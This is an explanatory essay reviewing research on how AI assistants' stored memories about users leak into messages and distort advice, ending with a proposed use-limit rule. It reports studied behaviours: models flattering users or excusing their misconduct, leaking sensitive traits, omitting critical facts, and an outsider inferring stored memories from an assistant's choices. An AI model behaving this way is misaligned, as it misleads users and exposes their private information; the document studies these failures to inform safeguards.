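When given a stricter instruction to avoid every association with the secret word, most models steered their stories conspicuously away from it. With the word "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety miles an hour. The guesser now picked the wrong story so consistently that reversing its choices recovered much of the signal.

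The effect disappeared for short jokes, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret word was. In five-paragraph essays, only one of the five models tested showed the effect. A secret seems to have little influence on the text when the task leaves the model few choices. A lone secret word is also much more prominent in a prompt than one fact among dozens in a user's memory.

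### Detecting memories in Claude's messages

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with user memories in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They took 15 facts about one invented user from CIMemories, the disclosure benchmark described earlier, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of them each time it wrote one of the benchmark's messages. They then trained a small open model as a classifier to predict from a message whether a particular fact had been in memory. For comparison, they used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge that checked only for explicit repetition of the fact.

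The researchers scored both by their *advantage*, which is the share of facts in memory that the classifier reports as present (the true-positive rate) minus the share of facts not in memory that it reports as present (the false-positive rate). Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and perfect detection has an advantage of 1.

| Detector | True positives | False positives | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
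| Classifier, default setting | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Classifier, set to the judge's false-positive rate | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0.116 |
| Judge that reads only the wording | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The classifier's advantage is more than five times the judge's, but at its default setting it raises a false alarm for almost one in three absent facts. At a stricter setting, where it makes as few false alarms as the judge, it finds 1.7 times as many of the facts as the judge does. Its errors would make it a poor tool for spying on one person. Suppose a certain fact is in memory for 100 of 1,000 messages. At the default setting, the classifier would flag 64 of those 100 messages and 287 of the other 900, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. At the stricter setting, it would flag 14 of the 100 and 22 of the 900.

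It is much better evidence that memories influence the text. Because the researchers selected the facts at random, a classifier can beat chance only by picking up traces that the facts left in the messages. Some traces were explicit. In an email explaining changes in the user's productivity, Claude wrote that the user had taken four days of leave to attend court, and both detectors picked this up. The memory also recorded that the user had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned them, but the classifier detected that this fact was in memory.

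The result comes from one invented user and one model, which Anthropic has since replaced. The classifier detected only whether a fact was present. Its advantage doesn't show how many memories left no visible hint and how many Claude hinted at without repeating, and a more careful judge of wording might have caught some of those hints.

### What a recipient can guess

*InferPriv*, the benchmark of routine messages, tests what a recipient like Dana's employer could work out from general knowledge alone, without training a classifier on thousands of sample emails. In each of its 950 cases, the assistant's memory includes three records that point to one sensitive attribute, such as a pregnancy or money trouble. A separate model reads the assistant's reply and makes up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. The score covers only tasks an assistant can complete without using the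 attribute. The researchers also subtract the rate of correct guesses when the three records are missing from memory, so that lucky guesses and clues from the rest of the profile don't count.

Each model was told to personalize the reply and, in a second condition, was also told not to overshare sensitive information and to include only what the recipient needs.

| Model | Attribute named, ordinary instruction | Attribute named, privacy instruction | Attribute guessed, ordinary instruction | Attribute guessed, privacy instruction |
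|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

The privacy instruction almost stopped four of the five models from naming the attribute and hardly affected how well they did the tasks. It reduced the recipient's correct guesses much less. With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but the recipient could still guess it in a quarter of cases. These rates are higher than the risk from a single message, because the assistant wrote five replies for each case and a case counted if any one of them was revealing.

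Part of the gap between naming and guessing comes from a narrow definition of naming. Under the ordinary instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol asked a hotel coordinator for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin" on behalf of a user with diabetes. Few people would call that discreet, but it didn't count as naming the condition because the list of forbidden words included "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin". Other clues were subtler, such as a request for fully cooked food for a pregnant user or a room away from the lifts for a user with insomnia.

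InferPriv suggests asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning the medicine. Many guests want a refrigerator, so the coordinator learns very little, and the user can still keep her insulin cold. But her diabetes still affected what the message said. Most people would welcome this use of a health condition, but a limit on use that covered the whole message would forbid it.

In one variation of the experiment, the researchers removed the name of the attribute from the records but kept the surrounding details, such as the itemized medical supplies. With the privacy instruction in place, the recipient's first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's user was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the records could name the attribute. This supports the earlier worry that deleting a stored label achieves little if the notes that support it remain.

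### When a trait changes a decision

Asking for a refrigerator is very different from steering someone away from a job. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Dana's job offer because it tested decisions. Seven models judged job applicants, loan requests and university applications. Software changed one characteristic of each application at a time and looked for characteristics that shifted the decision but that the model seldom cited in its written reasoning.

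In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application indicated that they belonged to a minority religion. When this changed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of cases. For one pair of applications with identical finances, neither explanation mentioned religion, but the model described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second.

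The effects were small, the models are more than a year old, and the trait was in the application rather than in a memory. But an assistant could explain its advice to Dana in the same way, by giving more weight to the commute when its memory of her mentions anxiety.

Small shifts are also easier to detect over many choices than in one. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could use ordinary requests to someone's assistant to work out what it had stored about that person, without seeing the memory or asking about it. Attacks designed to extract the stored text mostly failed under these conditions, but a method that inferred the information from the assistant's choices recovered a substantial part of it. The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google and Amazon, although the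 researchers tested only 20 stored facts on each.

Li and colleagues then tried three defences. Two screened each reply before it was sent, but after 16 further requests the outsider still recovered about 65% as much as with no defence in one case and 90% in the other. The third compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without personalization, and withheld choices once the total difference passed a limit. This is a rough form of use limit, and it reduced recovery considerably more. It also made the assistant worse at its tasks, because the choices that revealed the user's traits were often the ones that suited the user. The tests mostly covered everyday preferences, such as an interest in travel photography, and the main experiments used one fairly small open model.

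### How a strict disclosure limit becomes a use limit

These experiments don't rule out a stricter disclosure limit that forbids giving clues to a trait as well as stating it. But a strict enough version would also limit how the assistant uses the trait.

Suppose the rule is that Dana's employer may learn nothing from an email about whether the assistant's memory of her includes an anxiety disorder. In the strictest version, the employer knows everything else about the request and knows the assistant perfectly, having run it any number of times with and without the disorder in memory. Let *P* be the probability distribution of emails with the disorder in memory and *Q* the distribution without it. If an email is more likely under one distribution than the other, receiving it is evidence about whether Dana has the disorder. The employer learns nothing from any email only if *P* and *Q* are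 identical, which means that the disorder has no effect on what the assistant writes. This is the use limit defined earlier, applied to the whole text and therefore to every feature of it.

Computer security researchers have long called this condition *noninterference*. According to *AgentSecBench* (2026), a system meets the classical definition if changing a protected input cannot affect any output that somebody can observe.

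The argument also works for rules that tolerate a small leak. Let *A* be the set of emails that would lead the employer to guess "anxious". Then *P*(*A*) is the true-positive rate of the guess and *Q*(*A*) is its false-positive rate. The best advantage any observer can achieve is

max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|,

which mathematicians call the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. *Privacy Risk for anisotropic Langevin dynamics using relative entropy bounds* (2023) uses the same quantity to limit what an attacker can learn about a model's training data. No feature of the answer can become more or less likely by more than this distance because of the trait, so a cap on what observers can learn is also a cap on influence.

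In the earlier example, the assistant recommended the job in 70% of runs without the disorder in memory and in 45% with it. Someone who sees only the recommendation and guesses "anxious" whenever the assistant advises against the job will be right about 55% of anxious users and wrong about 30% of the others. The difference between those rates is an advantage of 0.25. A disclosure limit that capped this advantage at 0.1 would therefore forbid the steering, even if it included no rule about recommendations.

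A limit applied to each answer separately protects users much less when an observer can combine many answers. Suppose the observer sees the assistant's advice on 20 similar job offers, where each answer has the same probabilities and is independent of the rest, and guesses "anxious" if the assistant recommends fewer than 12 of them. The guess would be right for about 87% of anxious users and wrong for about 11% of the others, so the advantage rises from 0.25 to about 0.76. The two screening defences that Li and colleagues tested have this weakness.

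Defenders of disclosure limits can object that no real person is such an observer. The table shows that the conclusion does depend on how much the rule assumes the reader can know.

| What the limit requires | How to check it | What influence it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The answer doesn't name the trait | Search for words, or have a judge look for explicit statements | Any influence that avoids those words |
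| A sensible recipient couldn't guess the trait | Have a person or a model guess from the reply | Influence with many ordinary explanations, such as a request for a refrigerator |
| Someone who has studied the assistant couldn't tell | Train a classifier on its answers | Influence too slight or too rare for the classifier to find |
| No possible observer could learn anything | Show that the distributions are identical | None |

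The argument also doesn't apply to advice that only Dana reads, because even the strictest protection against outsiders doesn't restrict it. Defenders can therefore avoid a use limit by applying the rule only to text that other people receive, if they accept that it won't cover advice only the user reads.

A model also can't follow an exact version of the rule if the trait is in its context. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, point out that each piece of text a language model reads may slightly affect every word it writes afterwards, so a rule that allows no influence would block nearly everything. They propose measuring the influence instead. Their method makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how much the probabilities of the next words change. A workable rule of either kind therefore needs a threshold, unless the system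 keeps the trait out of the model's context.

There is some evidence that a disclosure rule works better when it also covers use. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users who each talked to an assistant over 80 sessions, and measured how many of the users' personal attributes a model could infer from the assistant's notes. Memory raised that number in the long run, because the assistant mentioned or assumed what it had already noted, and users confirmed it and added details.

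The researchers then edited the assistant's replies for ten sessions. With the replies unedited, a model newly inferred 96 of every 1,000 attributes. Removing the places where the assistant stated an attribute or asked the user to confirm it reduced this to 86. The assistant can also use an attribute without mentioning it, by including content that suits only people who have it. When the researchers removed that content too, the number fell to 58.

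Telling the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about attributes unless the user had raised them cut leakage to about the level seen without memory. The replies were as helpful as before and kept most of their continuity with earlier conversations. Kaneko and colleagues tested the instruction on only two open models, and they measured what accumulates in the notes, not what a reader learns from one answer. Still, the result suggests that a partial limit on use can harm replies less than the defence that Li and colleagues tested.

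### Influence that does no harm

Fairoze and colleagues treat any detectable influence as a failure of privacy. They write that a memory that has shaped a routine message has "already escaped the boundary it was supposed to stay within". This standard is reasonable for a secret that should have no bearing on a message to a stranger, but too strict for an assistant's conversations with its own user, who may want it to take her history into account. Arcuschin and colleagues more cautiously use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions and leave open whether a particular shift is wrong, since that depends on the task.

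Advantage measures how easily an observer can tell that a trait was present, which doesn't necessarily reflect harm. Suppose an assistant signed every letter for anxious users "Best wishes" and every letter for other users "Kind regards". An observer could identify the anxious users perfectly, but the sign-off itself would do them no harm. Now suppose the assistant left the side-effect rate out of one in every hundred vaccine answers to anxious users and always gave it to everyone else. If nothing else differed, the best possible advantage would be only 0.01, although some anxious users would get a worse answer because of the trait. A classifier might easily miss these omissions, which a use limit on facts is meant to prevent.

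The classifier experiment also can't show what the adoption books changed in the email about productivity. They may have made it warmer or a sentence longer, or moved one accomplishment ahead of another. To find out whether a change matters, we would have to choose a feature in advance, such as the recommendation or the warnings, and compare only that feature.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) examined whether models leave out information that people need before making a decision. Five models answered questions about 100 everyday situations. Three of them left out something critical more often when the memory described the user as anxious, overwhelmed by detailed health or money information and "not good with numbers" than when it contained irrelevant lines. The difference was 7 to 12 percentage points. The answers often included a note that something was missing, but the user still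 didn't have the information.

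## Do remembered traits make answers less accurate or more flattering?

A memory can change an answer without making it worse. It does harm if the answer becomes less accurate, omits something the user needs, or becomes sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters the user even when that makes it less accurate or the advice less sound. Suppose Dana cancels on a friend at the last minute for the third time and asks her assistant whether she was wrong. A kind answer can still tell her that the friend has good reason to be annoyed. If the assistant tells her she did nothing wrong, but would have told a user with no stored disorder that they were wrong, it has withheld honest advice because of what it knows about her.

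### Advice to people who were in the wrong

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for the questions they would normally ask an AI model. Each asked an average of 90 questions, on subjects from statistics to stress and personal finance.

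The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. In all ten cases the forum had blamed the person asking. Each dilemma ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

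Each model answered with no context, with a participant's full chat history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the participant that a model had written from those chats. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
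| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro would go from excusing them in 30% of answers to roughly 75%. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the user's context. They also asked participants how well Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had understood their personalities, and higher ratings didn't go with significantly more agreement from the models.

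Some models also became more agreeable when the added text was unrelated to the user. As a control, the researchers used machine-written conversations about factual topics and writing tasks, matched in length to each participant's chats. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with real chats may therefore not have depended on whose chats they were.

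The study had few participants, all of them students. The researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants directly, so they built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model more flattering. However, the model excused the user in 41% of answers even without any context.

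### Cases chosen to make memory fail

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. Each case in this benchmark pairs a short list of memories about an invented user with a new question. In the 200 cases that test sycophancy, the memories record beliefs or attributes that should not affect an objective answer, and the model fails if it defers to them. Another 200 test cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of life affects an answer about an unrelated area. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage.

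The researchers built these cases to provoke failure, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer. A program generated many versions of each pairing of memories and question, and searched for those that made three models fail most badly. The researchers then tested the best candidates on other models, and human reviewers removed any that seemed unnatural. This reduced the leakage candidates from 875 to 200. Leakage failure rates were about 15 percentage points higher on cases from after the test on other models than on cases from before it. Sycophancy failure rates differed little, as models were already failing at least 80% of the time.

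The scoring is also strict. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from the memories, and a score of 3 or more was a failure. Each model answered each case three times and failed the case if any answer failed. With only one answer counted per case, the median failure rate falls to about 87% for sycophancy and 28% for leakage. GPT-5.2, which did best in both categories, failed 36% of sycophancy cases and 1.5% of leakage cases by this measure.

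The judge made mistakes. A human annotator who checked a sample of its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with just under 80% of them. The annotator thought about a third of the answers the judge had failed for leakage were acceptable.

Two control experiments show that the memories caused most of the failures. When the researchers replaced each user's memories with those of a random other user, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. When they removed the memories entirely, about 30% of cases still failed on average across five models. Some of those failures may not be real, because the judge still saw the memories and may have marked an answer as deferential when it only happened to match them.

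Many of the sycophancy cases involve users' beliefs about the world or themselves, unlike Dana's case, which involves an inferred disorder. Pulipaka and colleagues found three common patterns: agreeing with a belief in memory, confirming the user's self-image, and deferring to expertise the user claims to have. The leakage cases are closer to Dana's situation. In one recurring pattern, a model applies the user's attributes to someone else. For example, Dana might ask how to help a colleague prepare a talk and get advice for a nervous speaker. The most leakage came from memories about education and formative experiences entering answers to health questions.

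*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Its 1,700 questions concern 20 users whose profiles come from long conversations between pairs of speakers. Overall scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. The drop is hard to interpret because just over half of the questions test whether a model gives similar answers to related questions. Such repetition may bore users but does them little harm.

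The separate sycophancy scores are more informative. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting factual errors that the researchers put into questions about the user's interests fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Its score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social disputes fell from 83 to between 43 and 51.

Part of the trouble began when the memory systems retrieved notes even for questions unrelated to the user's past conversations. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to each piece of text when it computes the next word, and it's only a rough guide to what influences an answer. Still, the pattern fits the failures, since an assistant given five notes about a user may treat them all as things it's supposed to use.

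### When a memory system saves the error and drops the correction

Suppose Dana tells her assistant that antibiotics would clear up her cold. The assistant explains that colds are viral and antibiotics don't work on viruses. The memory system saves a note that Dana prefers to treat colds with antibiotics. A month later, the note may bias an answer towards her mistake, whereas the original conversation would have included the correction.

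Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found evidence of this with a benchmark called MIST. They took about 600 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and morality, and for each one generated a conversation in which a user expresses a misconception that points to a particular wrong answer. A model then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. For questions the model got right with no context, the researchers measured how often it switched to the wrong answer that the misconception favoured. The table shows these rates for GPT-5.2.

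| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The increase was small for science and medicine but very large for moral questions, even though the researchers had chosen ones most people agree on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

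Further tests support the explanation that the systems lost the correction. When the simulated assistant criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which tends to keep some of what the assistant said. The rate hardly changed with Mem0, which mainly records what the user said. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Prose summaries that kept both sides also shortened the conversation, but they produced much less sycophancy than the extracted notes, so shortening alone wasn't enough to cause the problem.

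The prompt that introduced the information also mattered. Bensal and colleagues gave models the same complete conversation with either a minimal prompt or the prompt they used for memories. On moral questions, sycophancy rose from 12.6% with the minimal prompt to 21.4% with the memory prompt. Like the effect of the instruction to personalize in the experiment with students, this suggests that part of the harm comes from the instructions a model is given for using information about the user.

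The same influence can also improve an answer. When the simulated user held a correct belief, models switched to the right answer on roughly 40% of the science questions they had got wrong before, and on 72–87% of the moral ones. A rule that kept users' beliefs out of answers entirely would lose this benefit. A better rule would require the assistant to treat a stored belief as something the user thinks, and to check it before relying on it.

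### Whether the trait matters or any profile will do

MIST concerns beliefs that users have stated, so it can't show whether an assistant would agree more readily with the same statement because of who made it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people. In each message, the user wanted the assistant to support a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. Fourteen models replied to each message alone and after various kinds of added context, so any change in the replies came from the context.

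The researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, compared with the message alone.

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph description of the person the message was written for | +7.0 |
| Description of a very different person | +0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
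| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |
| Long conversation with the person the message was written for | +1.7 |
| Long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |

A description that matched the message had a clear effect, while a description of somebody else had almost none. Length can't explain this difference, because the long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. But in the experiment with students, unrelated text made three models more agreeable. So the effect of length alone seems to depend on the model and the material, which is a good reason to include irrelevant text of the same length in any test of a stored trait.

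All 14 models agreed more often when given the matching description, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was the same size whether the stakes of an error were medium or high. It weakened when a long conversation separated the description from the message.

The researchers wrote each message to tempt the model into agreeing with one particular person, which limits what the experiment shows. Describing the user as a nurse may lend weight to a mistaken claim about medicine, while describing them as a farmer would not. The result shows that relevant personal details can make a model less willing to correct someone. It doesn't show that any accurate detail would have this effect, or which part of the description was responsible. The people were also invented, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not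 an estimate of what happens to real users.

The long personal conversations had a smaller effect, and it made little difference whose they were. Agreement rose about as much when only about a tenth of the text was personal and the rest technical as when the whole conversation was personal. Personal talk in general seems to make models more accommodating, so a limit on particular traits wouldn't remove the effect.

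In a second experiment, on politics, Jain and colleagues found a clearer role for the information a model has about the user. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as abortion, immigration and taxes. Participants saw one explanation written with their chat history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own views. They also judged how accurately the model had inferred their politics from their chats.

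Having the chat history made no significant difference on its own, but the explanations moved closer to a participant's politics when the model had inferred them correctly. Explanations scored between a quarter and half a point higher when the model inferred the participant's views very accurately than when it could not infer them at all. The trait itself appears to matter here, and the model probably inferred it for many participants, since few of their questions were about politics.

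The strongest evidence that models follow a profile's content comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave models profiles that included a preference and asked them questions that called for a neutral answer. When they reversed the preference, for instance to favour a rival option, 94.8% of the answers reversed direction too.

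Another test repeated 1,000 questions that had already drawn sycophantic answers, this time with 20 different user profiles. More than half of the questions showed a general tendency towards sycophancy, and only 5.5% showed a bias tied to a particular profile. Some questions may therefore draw flattery whoever asks them, with the profile determining which opinion the model flatters.

### Wrong answers and missing options

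Memory can also make answers worse in ways other than increasing agreement. Wang and colleagues also took questions from standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, and rewrote them as things a user might ask. The correct answers didn't depend on the user, but adding a profile covering details such as age, job, income and health reduced the accuracy of the three models they tested by up to 4.3%. Models sometimes used a personal detail to frame an explanation that didn't need it, or turned a factual reply into personal advice.

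A loss of a few correct answers in a hundred is modest, and the researchers had phrased the questions in a way that might trigger personalization. They found a much larger effect on open-ended advice. For 100 requests, they collected all the options that models suggested to any of 50 invented users and identified which would be useful to each user. They then measured what share of the useful options a model offered. Averaged over 13 models, that share fell from 81% without personal information to 55% with retrieved conversations and 43% with a profile.

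People often want personalization to give them a shorter list. Someone who asks where to eat may prefer four restaurants to twenty, even if all twenty are suitable, but this measure counts the missing sixteen as a loss. It also depends on a model's judgement of what is useful, which human annotators agreed with about 84% of the time. The missing options also varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues concluded that personalization was amplifying social stereotypes. A user who sees four suggestions can't tell that a man, or someone in better health, would have seen a fifth.

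This result resembles the earlier finding that some models more often omit critical information when memory describes the user as anxious and bad with numbers. The advice about Dana's job offer could also omit critical information, by listing four ways to decline politely but no way to ask for a trial period.

### Unequal answers for different groups

If a model is told or infers a user's social group, it may also give some groups worse answers. According to *Safer for Whom?* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed matched descriptions of users before factual questions. Models answered less accurately and less truthfully when the description indicated weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States. This is serious because people who fit these descriptions may also have the most trouble checking the answers.

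Real conversations seem to produce much smaller differences between groups. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues took tens of thousands of conversations from people who had reported characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and religion, added a new question to the end of each, and had three open models answer it. Some questions were about what salary to request, and others were yes-or-no questions about benefits, medicine, law and politics. Earlier research had found that such histories could lead to different advice for different groups, but had mostly measured the direction of the differences, not their size.

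Where the recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other topics, those groups received different answers to at most 2.5 questions in 50. Individual conversations differed much more, by up to $20,000 for salaries and 50 percentage points for the yes-or-no questions.

The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the advice. A user who had discussed job hunting might get a different salary figure from one who had discussed travel, whatever their age or gender. The models also had trouble inferring users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, did better than always guessing the largest group for only two of the seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency.

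These findings may differ from those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues because an explicit description gives the model a label, while a single conversation gives it only weak and ambiguous clues. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that other researchers have found that explicit labels and conversation histories have different effects. If this explanation is right, a memory system that writes "limited English, left school at 16" in a user's file could create an inequality that hardly existed while the evidence was scattered through old chats. None of these studies directly tested the effect of turning scattered evidence into a label, and they also used different models and questions.

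The results also show that a rule about group membership can prevent only some of the differences in advice. Topics partly act as proxies for social groups, because different groups talk to AI models about different things. But most of the variation that Neplenbroek and colleagues found was between individuals and had little to do with any group. Advising one person to ask for $20,000 less because of an earlier chat about holidays is a defect even if it affects all groups equally. A limit on using ethnicity or gender would not prevent this, because the formal definition counts the old conversation as part of *m*, everything else in memory, rather than as the trait *t*.

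### Flattery is not persuasion

Evidence of sycophancy doesn't show that knowing someone's traits makes a model more persuasive, because repeating a user's opinions is different from changing them. Testing persuasion would require measuring people's opinions or choices before and after a conversation, both when the model has access to their traits and when it doesn't. None of these experiments did so. Jain and colleagues measured how closely a political explanation matched a participant's views, but did not test whether reading such explanations would shape those views over time.

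The reversed preferences show that a model can slant an answer to fit a line in a user's profile. Someone who wanted to steer users could exploit this, for example by presenting a product in terms of whatever each user already values. But a slanted answer may still fail to convince anyone, so the worry about hidden influence on Dana's choices rests mainly on the earlier argument about autonomy, which these experiments neither confirm nor refute.

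### Which uses to limit

The evidence best supports a limit on how far a user's traits can change what an assistant presents as true. When a user's message contains a false claim, *g* would be whether the answer corrects it, and the assistant would have to correct such claims at the same rate with and without the trait on record. The limit should cover stored beliefs as well as inferred traits. Otherwise it would miss the cases in MIST, where the user had stated the misconception and the memory system had saved it.

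Judgements about the user's own conduct need a more careful rule, because a trait can affect how much the user is to blame. If cancelling on a friend was the only way Dana could avoid a panic attack, most people would judge her less harshly. The assistant can ask her what happened, and she can mention her anxiety if she wants it to count. It shouldn't excuse her because of a diagnosis it guessed and never mentioned.

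Limiting every use of memory would take away much that helps people. PersistBench includes 100 cases in which the model should use what it remembers, such as a preference or constraint the user has already explained, and the median model fully succeeded in more than 80% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of helpful memories in only 2% of these cases, but it brought irrelevant memories into its answers in 18% of the cases that test for such leakage. For GPT-4o, the rates were 53% and 13%. Using memory well and keeping it out of unrelated answers seem to be largely separate abilities, so developers can try to improve one without giving up the other.

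These studies also give little reason to restrict tone. They measured whether models agreed with users, brought up irrelevant details or left things out, but not whether gentler wording did any harm. Wang and colleagues found that people's ratings of an answer's usefulness didn't fall in proportion to the changes the study measured. They also note that matching a user's mood may be welcome in a companion app but out of place in a factual answer.

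Remembered traits should affect lists of options more than facts but less than tone. If Dana has said that she can't work nights, an assistant should leave night shifts out of its job suggestions. If it has only inferred that she is anxious, it could put quieter jobs near the top, but it should still include a well-paid job that involves public speaking.

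## How a use limit could be written and built into an assistant

A limit that protects facts strictly, lists of options less strictly and tone hardly at all must still be written as a rule that engineers can build and users can understand. Unlike a credit law, the rule has to specify more than a trait and an outcome.

### What the rule has to name

A use limit that names only "anxiety disorder" is too narrow, because the model could infer the disorder again from notes about sleepless nights. The rule has to cover those notes whenever the assistant treats them as evidence of the disorder, along with proxies such as a regular appointment with a therapist. It also has to specify whether it covers traits and beliefs the user has stated.

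The rule must name the tasks it covers, because a memory that helps with one question can mislead on another. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a user who has bought and personally stored bitcoin since 2013. If this user asks how to buy bitcoin, the assistant can reasonably skip the basics. If the user asks what to invest in, the memory is evidence of experience, but not that the user wants more bitcoin or that it would be a good investment. If the user wants help with a CV, the memory is irrelevant.

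The next part of a use limit covers the features of the answer, which are its facts, recommendations, listed options, level of detail and tone. Level of detail is the hardest to write a rule for. For example, leaving out a vaccine's side-effect rate can be described as either withholding a fact or keeping the answer short. A rule can avoid this dispute by listing what counts as a fact, such as any figure the user asked for and any serious risk.

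Because a model that has read about a trait can't ignore it completely, the rule also needs a tolerance. In the notation used earlier, a use limit with tolerance *ε* requires that

|Pr[*g*(*M*(*q*, *m*, *t*)) = *y*] − Pr[*g*(*M*(*q*, *m*, *t*′)) = *y*]| ≤ *ε*

for every outcome *y*, every pair of values *t* and *t*′, and every question *q* that the rule covers. With *ε* = 0.05, an assistant that recommends the job in 70% of runs without the disorder on record and 67% with it complies, and one that drops to 45% does not. Even a small tolerance affects many people when an assistant is popular. If a million anxious users ask about a job offer, a shift of 0.05 changes the recommendation for about 50,000 of them.

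Finally, the rule needs exceptions, most obviously for consent and danger. It also needs an order of priority to determine how the assistant responds when Dana asks about the vaccine's risks while she is struggling to breathe.

### A rule for Dana's four requests

A rule covering the email, the job offer, the vaccine question and the crisis might read as follows.

1. **Traits.** This rule covers any health condition the assistant has inferred about the user, and any stored note it treats as evidence of that condition.
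2. **Facts.** The assistant gives the figures, risks and warnings it would give with no record of the condition, unless the condition changes which facts apply to the user.
3. **Advice outside health.** On work, money, education and housing, the condition does not change which option the assistant recommends, or which options, advantages and drawbacks it lists.
4. **Messages to other people.** The condition changes nothing in a message written for someone else to read.
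5. **Tone.** In answers that only the user reads, the condition may change the wording, but not remove anything protected by clauses 2 and 3.
6. **Consent.** If the user asks the assistant to take the condition into account, it may do so for that request. Otherwise it may raise the subject only through questions it would ask any user.
7. **Safety.** When a message suggests immediate danger, the assistant may use anything it remembers to choose its words and suggestions. A memory may be a reason to urge emergency care, but never a reason not to. This clause overrides the others.

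Under clause 4, the email asks to move the presentation and gives no reason that hints at Dana's health. If she wants the email to give her reason, she can ask for that under clause 6. The job advice lists the same advantages and drawbacks anyone else would see, including the public speaking. The answer about the vaccine may be gentle, but it includes the rate of one in 100,000.

The exception in clause 2 is for cases like pregnancy, which changes the risks of some drugs. The assistant may wrongly infer that a user is pregnant, so the safest course is to give every user who might be pregnant the same conditional warning. This also warns users whose pregnancy the assistant failed to notice.

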